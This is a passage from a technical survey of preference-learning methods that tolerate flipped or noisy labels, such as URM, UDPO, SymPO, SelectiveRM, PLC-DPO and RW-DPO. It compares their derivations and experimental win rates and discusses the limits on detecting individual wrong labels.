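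This dependence on the model's current predictions is a problem when the labels are biased. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 80% of pairs and the model has learned to favour length. Its predictions then disagree most with the labels in pairs where the shorter answer won, and URM gives those pairs almost no weight. A loss that tolerates flipped labels can therefore reinforce a bias by discounting the labels that contradict it.

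### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so the assumed rate may be wrong. Wang and colleagues claim that overestimating the rate is harmless. They prove that their loss still reaches the "unbiased optimal solution" when the labels are cleaner than assumed, and conclude that developers can choose a high value of $a$. They extend the claim to instance-dependent noise, where the assumed rate need only match or exceed the highest flip rate of any pair.

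The proof assumes that people prefer the better answer with probability 1, which makes the ideal margin infinite. If the assumed flip rate is above the true one, the loss also drives the margin to infinity, so overestimating the rate does no harm in this case. The synthetic check has the same limitation because it uses a single pair in which one answer is always preferred.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, most preferences are uncertain, and the conclusion no longer holds. If the share of labels for an answer is $q$ and the assumed flip rate is $\hat\eta$, the loss fits a probability of

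$$\frac{q - \hat\eta}{1 - 2\hat\eta}$$

and once $q$ reaches $1-\hat\eta$, it fits certainty. The next table applies this to labels with no flips at all.

| Assumed flip rate | True 0.60 | True 0.70 | True 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an assumed rate of 0.2, a true preference of 0.70 becomes 0.83, and the margin rises from 0.85 to 1.61. At $\beta = 0.1$, a UDPO policy would raise the log-probability of the better answer relative to the other by 16.1 instead of 8.5. The last row matters most in practice because Wang and colleagues recommend $a = 0.8$, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.44. At that setting, the ideal model treats an answer as certainly better once it wins about 56% of the labels.

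Wang and colleagues also state that rDPO lacks this tolerance for high estimates. But if preferences are certain, as they assume, an overestimated rate also leads rDPO to an infinite margin. The practical difference is that the URM loss levels off at zero for large margins, while the rDPO loss falls without limit.

Wang and colleagues prove separately that overestimation does not change the ranking of the two answers, so its harm depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. A developer who keeps pairs with margins above some threshold would keep too many pairs of nearly equal answers, and a UDPO policy would move too far from the reference model on those pairs.

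In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found that two methods that tolerate flipped labels were less accurate than the standard loss when no labels were flipped. They drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model with known parameters and measured the error in each method's estimates relative to the size of the true parameters. With no flips, the error was 0.16 for the standard loss, 0.45 for rDPO with a positive assumed flip rate, and 0.31 for a likelihood from a 1988 paper by Copas that allows for misclassified labels. They did not test URM.

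### Losses that need no flip rate

At high values of $a$, the URM loss becomes almost proportional to the simpler sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-\Delta)$. At the recommended $a = 0.8$, the relative weights of any two pairs differ by at most 25% between the two losses. URM at this setting is therefore close to the sigmoid loss, which uses no estimate of the flip rate.

The sigmoid loss belongs to the family of symmetric losses, for which $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ is a constant $K$. The effect of uniform flips on such a loss is simple:

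$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(\Delta) + \eta\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell(\Delta) + \eta K$$

With a symmetric loss, flipped labels scale down the average loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum as long as the flip rate is below one half. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this result to preference data and called the resulting version of DPO SymPO. They also considered the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat stretches.

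Symmetric losses recover the order of the answers but not the size of the difference. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the true preference is 0.7 or 0.99. Nishimori and colleagues argue that order is enough. They prove that if a reward function ranks all answers correctly, the policy that maximises it under a KL penalty has a higher true reward on average than the reference model. The improvement may be well short of the best possible, and the guarantee assumes unlimited data and flip rates that do not depend on the content of the answers.

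They go further than earlier work by allowing different flip rates for labels that favour the first answer and labels that favour the second. Randomly swapping the answers turns this noise into uniform noise at the average rate, which handles annotators who lean towards one position. Their motivating example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model, is harder to handle. If GPT-4's style is recognisable in the text, swapping the answers does not hide it, and a reward model can learn the style as an artifact.

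Nishimori and colleagues trained models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward, for 100 passes through the data. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on new pairs was 73.9% for the standard loss and 85.6% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, the accuracies were 58.3% and 68.8%. Uniform flips don't change the order an ideal model learns, so the standard loss's low accuracy here must come from memorising a limited dataset.

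*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) instead uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the policy to perform well across a range of possible data distributions around the observed one. Its method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, and a single parameter controls the reduction. In the paper's experiments, flipping 10% and 30% of pairs made the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grow more slowly over one pass through the data, which is expected if flips shrink the margins that DPO fits.

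A later method, DPO-PRO, applies the same approach to each pair's preference probability. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the uncertainty lies in this probability, since an annotator may judge the same pair differently on different days and collecting more data does not remove the inconsistency.

In robust statistics, a loss is redescending if the influence of an outlier falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) found that none of the existing DPO variants it examined met this criterion, and proposed Hölder-DPO as the first that did. The later UDPO weight fades in a similar way at strongly negative margins. Hölder-DPO has an extra parameter, with a default of 2.0, that may need tuning for each dataset. It also estimates how many labels are wrong and which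 ones.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested their losses on HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with the original labels and with 20% or 40% of them flipped. They trained each policy for three passes, and GPT-5 judged its answers to 1,000 prompts against those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B in percent, with a column for each added flip rate.

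| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

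UDPO's lead over DPO is large and grows with the flip rate. Its lead over rDPO averages only 1.2 points, and a win rate near 85% on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about ±2 points. Dr. DPO beat UDPO by almost six points on summaries with 40% of labels flipped. With the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, UDPO led by more on average, with a win rate of 79.4% against 76.6% for Dr. DPO, 74.5% for rDPO and 65.9% for DPO.

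IPO makes no allowance for flipped labels, but its squared loss targets a fixed margin, which limits overfitting. On summaries without added flips, it beat DPO by 14 points and matched UDPO. The same pattern appeared on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B and no added flips, where DPO scored 65.4%, IPO 72.7% and UDPO 74.3%. Part of DPO's deficit in these experiments may therefore come from too much training rather than wrong labels.

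Wang and colleagues tested the reward models by using them to pick the best of 20 samples from the fine-tuned model, then comparing that pick with the model's default answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 69.1% with the standard loss, 68.6% with debiasing and 77.5% with URM. For Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogues at the same flip rate, URM won 58.2% of comparisons, while the standard reward model won only 43.9%, so its picks were worse than no selection. Since best-of-*n* depends only on the order of the scores, these gains reflect better ranking, not better estimates of preference strength.

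They then used reward models trained with each loss for reinforcement learning with Qwen-3-1.7B. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the resulting policy won 48.5% of comparisons when the reward model was trained with the standard loss and 56.5% when it was trained with URM.

In another test, pairs with similar reward scores were most likely to have their labels flipped. At an average flip rate of 40%, Qwen-3-1.7B scored 56.4% with DPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 68.0% with UDPO. This kind of noise is a milder problem than noise that makes most labels wrong on a recognisable type of prompt.

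UDPO also scored higher than DPO, 67.6% to 62.6%, in a check with three human annotators and 100 prompts, but that sample is too small to confirm a five-point difference.

Luo and colleagues compared cDPO and rDPO, older losses that they did not develop, and gave both the true flip rate. They also propose a rival method that weights each pair separately. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, and a separate reward model judged its answers against those of a DPO policy trained on clean labels. A score of 50% would mean that the flips did no harm.

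| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

Debiasing recovered most of the lost performance when 10% of labels were flipped and about a third of it when 30% were. Label smoothing lowered performance further at every flip rate, which fits the calculation that it weakens preferences twice.

Nishimori and colleagues, however, found no benefit from rDPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs and gave rDPO the true flip rate. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 55.5% for DPO, 54.4% for cDPO, 55.2% for rDPO and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, the win rates of DPO, cDPO and rDPO differed by less than a percentage point, and the sigmoid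 loss led by about 2.5 points.

The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Nishimori and colleagues made one pass through the data, Luo and colleagues two, and Wang and colleagues three. With 20% of labels flipped, rDPO's advantage over DPO rises in the same order, from −0.2 points on HH-RLHF to 4.9 on UltraFeedback and 8.9 for Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, all methods scored between 29.3% and 30.4% after one pass, except the two that judge each pair separately. After two passes, average scores ranged from 36.8% for cDPO to 45.3% for rDPO. If this explanation is right, a corrected loss matters most when training runs long enough for the model to memorise labels, and stopping earlier may give some of the same benefit. The three experiments also differ in model, judge and $\beta$, so the comparison is only suggestive.

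In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO, which corrects for the overall flip rate, reduced the relative error from 0.63 to 0.41, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. But the angle between the estimated and true parameters, which determines how well a model ranks answers, was 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO. The correction made the estimated preference strengths more accurate without improving the ranking. The models were linear and had little capacity to memorise labels, so the simulations don't measure the benefit that a different loss may have in a large network.

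In a second set of simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they would with an artifact. The angle rose to 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, so correcting for the overall flip rate did not reduce the bias.

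## Finding and correcting individual wrong labels

The losses in the previous section apply the same rule to every pair. A developer who knew which labels were wrong could remove or reverse only those. How well a developer can identify the wrong labels depends on how much evidence a single label provides.

### The limit on detection

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues proved a limit on detecting flips from a single annotation. Suppose a developer knows the true margin $d$ between two answers and thinks beforehand that the label is as likely to be flipped as correct. A correct label favours the better answer with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped label favours it with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse answer. This rule fails with probability

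$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. No rule can do better, because careful annotators also prefer the worse answer some of the time. At a margin of 1, 27% of them do, and their labels look exactly like flips.

Flips are usually rarer than correct labels, which makes wrong labels harder to identify. With a flip rate of 20%, a label that contradicts a margin of 1 has only a 40% probability of being flipped, so a developer who wants the fewest errors would leave it unchanged. Such a label is more likely flipped than correct only when the margin exceeds 1.39. At a margin of 3, the probability reaches 83%.

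Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires margins of about $\log n$. For 60,000 pairs the margin is 11, at which only one annotator in 60,000 would prefer the worse answer. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so no method can find all their flips. The missed flips do limited harm to the ranking because, as Luo and colleagues explain, clear-cut pairs determine the direction of the preferences, and close pairs mostly carry information about their strength.

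Collecting more labels can overcome the limit if the fault lies in the pair itself, for example because the annotation software swapped the two answers. At a margin of 1, taking the majority of three independent labels reduces the error from 27% to 18%, and taking the majority of five reduces it to 12%. If annotators err independently, a second person's label doesn't show whether the first annotator made a mistake, but it does help estimate how many people prefer each answer, which training requires.

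Knowing how flips arise also helps. If one annotator is careless, or one kind of prompt confuses people, the developer can start from higher odds of a flip for those pairs. Most of the methods below instead use other pairs, a second model or a few verified labels to estimate the margin more accurately. A better estimate can bring a method closer to the limit but not past it, since the limit already assumes the margin is known.

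### Comparing labels with those of similar answers

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM trains a pointwise reward model on answers that each have their own score or label. It assumes that similar answers should have similar labels and leaves out the labels that fit this pattern worst.

The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. One distribution consists of the labelled answers and the other of the reward model's predictions. Training repeats five steps:

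1. A frozen language model converts each prompt and answer into a vector $z_i$. This step is needed only once.
2. The reward model predicts a score $\hat r_j$ for every answer.
3. The cost of matching label $i$ with prediction $j$ is $C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$. It is low only if the two answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
4. A solver finds the cheapest plan $T$ that matches a share $\kappa$ of the total mass. No answer can contribute more than its equal share.
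5. The reward model takes a training step on the loss $\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$.

Suppose the correct egg answer is labelled "bad", but the model gives it and several similar answers high scores. The label is a poor match for those predictions because they disagree with it, and for the prediction on a truly bad answer because the answers are different. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the plan can leave a fifth of the mass unmatched, probably including the faulty label. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so the model would have to fit the faulty label too. Pan and colleagues found that $\kappa$ worked best near one minus the flip rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

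They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, after converting the scores to binary labels and flipping some training labels. The table compares the mean squared error of standard training, SelectiveRM and ILDE, the strongest earlier method, on unflipped test labels.

| Dataset | Standard | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
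| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM reduced the error by 11% to 36% compared with standard training, but it beat ILDE only slightly. Most of the gain came from leaving samples out. When Pan and colleagues removed the distance between answers from the cost function and kept partial matching, the error on HelpSteer rose only from 0.063 to 0.065.

In these tests, Pan and colleagues trained a three-layer network rather than a full reward model. Its inputs were frozen embeddings from an existing reward model that had already learned from preference data. Such a network has less capacity to memorise labels than a language model with billions of trainable weights, and the embeddings may already separate good answers from bad ones. Pan and colleagues obtained similar gains with embeddings from Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The errors also measure accuracy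 on single answers, not how often the model picks the better answer in a pair.

Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They used DeepSeek-V3 to score the policies' safety on three benchmarks of harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards. The best score is 1.

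| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B, standard | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Llama 2 7B, SelectiveRM | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

The gains range from one to five points. A policy that refused more requests of every kind would also score higher, so these results alone don't establish that the policy judges harm better. They are only indirect evidence about DPO, which doesn't need a reward model, although a developer may use one to label or choose the preference pairs beforehand.

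Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if annotators regularly label long answers as good, those labels agree with one another, and a correct label for a long, poor answer looks inconsistent.

### Two reward models that select each other's data

In ordinary training, a wrong label often produces a high loss because it contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of each HH-RLHF pair over several passes through the data. Most pairs had a low, stable loss. Some had a high loss throughout, and others had a fluctuating loss, including pairs that people also found hard to judge. Training a reward model on only the most stable, low-loss half of the pairs led to a better policy than training one on all of them.

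A simple remedy is to drop the pairs with the highest loss, but if the model has learned something false, this would remove the evidence against its mistake. The model will have a high loss on correct labels and a low loss on labels that share the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models together. For each batch, each model computes the margin of every pair and selects the pairs with the largest margins. Each model then trains on the pairs the other selected. The share of pairs selected is one minus the estimated flip rate, so at an estimated flip rate of 40%, each model trains on 60% of the batch. Each pass also presents the pairs from easiest (largest margin) to hardest, to keep the two models at a similar level.

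The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a Llama 3 reward model with 3 billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is for standard training, and the second is for the collaborative method. The column headings give the share of training labels that the researchers flipped.

| Training data | Test data | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 → 72.4 | 66.5 → 70.4 | 60.0 → 61.1 |
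| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 → 77.6 | 65.8 → 76.2 | 64.4 → 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 → 73.6 | 67.3 → 71.7 | 62.6 → 64.1 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 → 74.6 | 70.2 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 → 86.2 | 69.4 → 78.8 | 60.6 → 69.4 |

The abstract highlights a gain of 9.94 points on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF with 40% noise. On the same test, the gain was 11.1 points without added flips, so the gain at 40% noise cannot come mainly from removing the added flips. It may come from removing faults already in HH-RLHF, or from the easy-to-hard order. The Skywork-Reward results are better evidence that the method finds flips, because the gain rose from 2.3 points without added flips to 9.4 points at 20% noise.

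Better reward models also led to better policies. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with the collaborative reward model won 44% of comparisons and lost 14%, while the policy trained with the standard reward model won 32% and lost 25%. Zhang and colleagues also extend the method to DPO, where each of two policies uses its implicit rewards to select pairs for the other.

The second model helps only where the two models make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same data may both memorise random flips, but not necessarily the same ones at the same time. If most labels favour long answers, both will learn that preference, and neither will select the pairs that contradict it.

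### Four ways to handle suspect pairs in DPO

DPO has no explicit reward model, so most methods use the policy's own margins to find wrong labels. *ROPO* (2025) filters the data by giving each pair a weight and fixing the total weight. The training loss is then lowest when the pairs with the highest losses get zero weight, which removes their influence on the policy.

Filtering can fail when noise is heavy. Zhang and colleagues adapted ROPO to train reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy was 72.9% with 20% of labels flipped but 51.3% with 40% flipped, close to guessing and well below the 64.4% for standard training. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) also object that filtering wastes information, since a flipped pair would be useful with its label reversed.

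PerpCorrect, introduced in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), reverses suspect labels before DPO training begins. It compares the two answers' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A model that already follows human preferences should assign the better answer a higher probability, so if the chosen answer has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label is probably wrong. The method first trains a separate model on a small set of verified pairs, then adds the clearest cases from the noisy data to the training set, reversing their labels where necessary. The verified pairs are the main safeguard because they don't depend on the noisy labels.

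RE-PO (2026) uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden facts and fitting a model to those estimates. The hidden fact is whether a label is correct. Given the current margin, the method estimates that probability, $c$, and trains on the observed label with weight $c$ and the reversed label with weight $1-c$. If every pair has the same flip rate, the combined push on the margin is

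$$c\,\sigma(-\Delta) - (1-c)\,\sigma(\Delta) = c - \sigma(\Delta)$$

This is the URM weight from the previous section. When all pairs share one flip rate, the procedure therefore has the same gradient as a loss that never identifies individual flips. The weight is never negative for flip rates below one half, so even a strongly contradicted pair does not push the policy towards the opposite preference.

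FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026), uses logistic regression on features of each pair to predict the probability that its label was flipped. It could learn, for instance, that annotators make more mistakes on certain kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues point out that its estimates are reliable only if this model of the flips is correct. That is hard to check when a feature affects both errors and preferences. If annotators often choose the longer answer, the labels alone don't show whether they value the detail or have mistaken length for quality.

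### PLC-DPO: keep, reverse or neutralise

Posterior Label Correction DPO (PLC-DPO) assigns each pair weights for three states. A clean pair keeps its label, a flipped pair has its label reversed, and a tie should have a margin near zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO margin $m$ of every pair in the batch.
2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, measures how far the pair lies from the average.
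3. Give the three states the scores

$$\ell_{\text{clean}} = \log \pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{flip}} = \log \pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = \log \pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

where the $\pi$ terms are fixed starting weights and the $\tau$ terms control how quickly the scores change with $z$. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum to obtain weights $q_{\text{clean}}$, $q_{\text{flip}}$ and $q_{\text{tie}}$ that add up to 1.

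4. Combine three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = -q_{\text{clean}} \log \sigma(m) - q_{\text{flip}} \log \sigma(-m) + q_{\text{tie}} \log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

5. Compute a confidence $C$, which is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight:

$$C = \left(\frac{\max(q) - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{\kappa}$$

6. Update the policy on $(1-\gamma C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}$, treating the weights as constants. The strength $\gamma$ is zero for the first 7% of training and then rises to at most 0.85.

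The exponent $\kappa$ is 0.8 and is unrelated to the share of mass in SelectiveRM. Cho and colleagues set $\tau_{\text{dir}}$ to 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{tie}}$ to 1.15 in their main experiments. Assuming equal starting weights, a pair two standard deviations below the average then has a flip weight of about 0.99, and the reversed label accounts for about 84% of the pair's total loss weight.

Because step 2 subtracts the average margin, which normally becomes positive during training, a pair can have a negative $z$ even if the policy agrees with its label, but less strongly than average. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, all on hard pairs, the flip state had the highest weight for 26% of pairs. With 30% flipped, it had the highest weight for half of the pairs. They describe the weights as training signals rather than an audit of the data.

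In an ablation on UltraFeedback with no added label flips, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO across four benchmarks. The win rate fell to 57.6% without the tie state and to 51.6% without the flip state. Removing the warm-up and confidence reduced it to 48.9%, so the corrections are harmful if they start too early or act on weak evidence.

The tie state matters more when the data contain many forced choices. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs with arbitrarily labelled pairs of equally scored answers, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. On pairs from MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators agreed and 0.100 when most called a tie, a small difference in the right direction.

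### RW-DPO: a separate weight for each pair

Luo and colleagues' own method, Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives each pair a weight $w$ and models the probability of the observed label as

$$w\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $w = 1$ the pair trains as in DPO, with $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it has no effect, and with $w = 0$ its label is reversed. If every pair had the same weight, this would be the exact likelihood loss for a known flip rate. A single label is not enough to estimate its weight, so a penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough.

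Like PLC-DPO, RW-DPO scales the margins by their spread, but it doesn't subtract their average, so a pair with a positive margin always keeps its full weight. In the language-model experiments, a pair lost weight when its margin was more than 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero.

In these experiments, no pair's weight could fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO acted as a soft filter, reducing the influence of low-weight pairs but never reversing their labels. When the margin is near zero, a pair with a weight of 0.54 affects training only 8% as strongly as a fully trusted one.

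In simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a clear preference, meaning a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% and 15%. A simple regression that drops the worst-fitting pairs did about as well as RW-DPO, flagging 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the correct labels. When the simulation allowed flips at margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO found only 70% of the flips, as the detection limit would suggest.

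### Tests with flipped labels

Cho and colleagues flipped labels at random in UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass over the data. They used a Skywork reward model to compare the trained model's answers to the 80 open-ended Vicuna questions with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels. The table gives the win rates in percent at four flip rates.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
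|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 questions, each win rate has a sampling error of about ±11 points, and Cho and colleagues do not report how much the win rates vary between random seeds. In a separate test without added flips, PLC-DPO's score on the same questions had a standard deviation of 7 points over three seeds. PLC-DPO leads ROPO at all four flip rates, but the lead at any one rate is uncertain.

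They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on two other preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, and compared each policy with one trained with DPO on the same labels. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Dataset and flip rate | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, 0% | 46.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% | 49.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% | 55.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, 0% | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
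| ORPO-mix, 20% | 49.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 49.8 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO did no harm when the labels were unaltered, whereas ROPO's filtering halved its wins on Nectar. The DPO opponent also deteriorated as noise increased, so the rising scores do not mean that the policies improved.

Luo and colleagues compared methods more carefully, using three seeds and 2,000 test prompts. Their UltraFeedback experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, described in the previous section for DPO, cDPO and rDPO, also included PLC-DPO, trained with its published settings, and RW-DPO, trained for two passes. A score of 50% again means that a policy matched DPO trained on clean labels. The last two columns show how well RW-DPO found the flipped labels.

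| Flip rate | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Flips flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 50% |

Both methods maintained their win rates at every flip rate, but rDPO and label smoothing did not in the same experiment. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points for RW-DPO at a 30% flip rate and at most 1.8 points elsewhere, so RW-DPO and the other method that maintained its win rate are effectively tied.

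It is less clear that they succeeded by finding wrong labels. RW-DPO missed about 70% of the flips, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had correct labels. PLC-DPO's corrections were no more likely to fall on flipped pairs than on others. This comparison may be unfair to PLC-DPO, because Luo and colleagues calculated its corrections from the final policy, which could have memorised the flips over two passes, but took RW-DPO's weights from the second pass itself. Cho and colleagues measured PLC-DPO's weights during training and found an average flip weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

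Perfect correction would also give a score of only about 50%, yet both methods exceeded that, even without added flips. After one pass with no added flips, RW-DPO already scored 48.8% against DPO's 37.8%. Its lead was only 5.2 points when 30% of labels were flipped. UltraFeedback's original labels may contain enough errors to explain the gain. Alternatively, giving less weight to contradicted pairs may let the policy move faster in the direction it has already taken, which would help when training is short.

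Accuracy on clean preference labels points to the second explanation. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, the methods with the highest win rates, predicted only 61.2% and 61.0% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for label smoothing.

### Can a model confirm its own mistakes?

A method that uses the policy's margins to correct labels can reinforce a bias in the same way as URM, by discounting the labels that contradict that bias. Reversing those labels strengthens the false preference further, so later margins contradict the original labels even more.

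Cho and colleagues recognise that early mistakes could become permanent. To prevent this, they use a warm-up, a confidence term, a fixed reference model and weights that the policy cannot change within the same update. Only 1.9% of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the method recognised flipped labels, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Early mistakes therefore don't seem to have become permanent in this test, in which 20% of the labels were flipped at random.

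To measure how well the flip weights identified flipped pairs, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5. With random flips, the chance was 0.731 after the standard warm-up and 0.734 after the longer one.

The results were much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs, at 0.29, 0.37, 0.49 and 0.59 for flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They emphasise that the figure rises with the flip rate, but at 5% and 10% it is well below guessing. At 5%, the average flip weight was 0.07 for the flipped pairs and 0.28 for the others, so the policy's margins supported the wrong labels more than the right ones. Errors on hard pairs are also more realistic than random errors, since annotators are most likely to misjudge difficult answers.

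They also reply by comparing the flip weights with an independent reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs. The reward model disagreed with the dataset's label on 22.9% of them, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with a score of 0.779 on the same scale, which suggests that the flip weights don't merely reflect the policy's own errors. But the reward model was the same Skywork model that judged most of their experiments, so reversing labels it disagrees with should raise the win rate under that judge even when the original labels are right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge instead, the Qwen2.5-7B policy's win rate against DPO on the Vicuna questions fell from 76.9% to 61.3%.

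Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the right preferences if the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction. Random flips normally leave that direction intact. But if the flips depend on the content of the answers, even a minority can turn the initial fit towards the wrong preference, and RW-DPO then stays near that fit. The theory covers linear models and settings that allow reversal, so it doesn't apply to their language-model runs.

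In the previous section's simulations, where flips depended on an unrelated feature, RW-DPO reduced the average angle between the estimated and true preferences only from DPO's 0.591 to 0.566. Training on the correct labels gave 0.153. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO reduced the angle from 0.277 to 0.242, but at 40% it did no better than DPO, and no other method recovered the true direction either. Correction by margins therefore fails when an artifact affects enough labels, because the policy learns the artifact first and the margins used to find wrong labels then reflect it.

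## Reward models trained to ignore length and format

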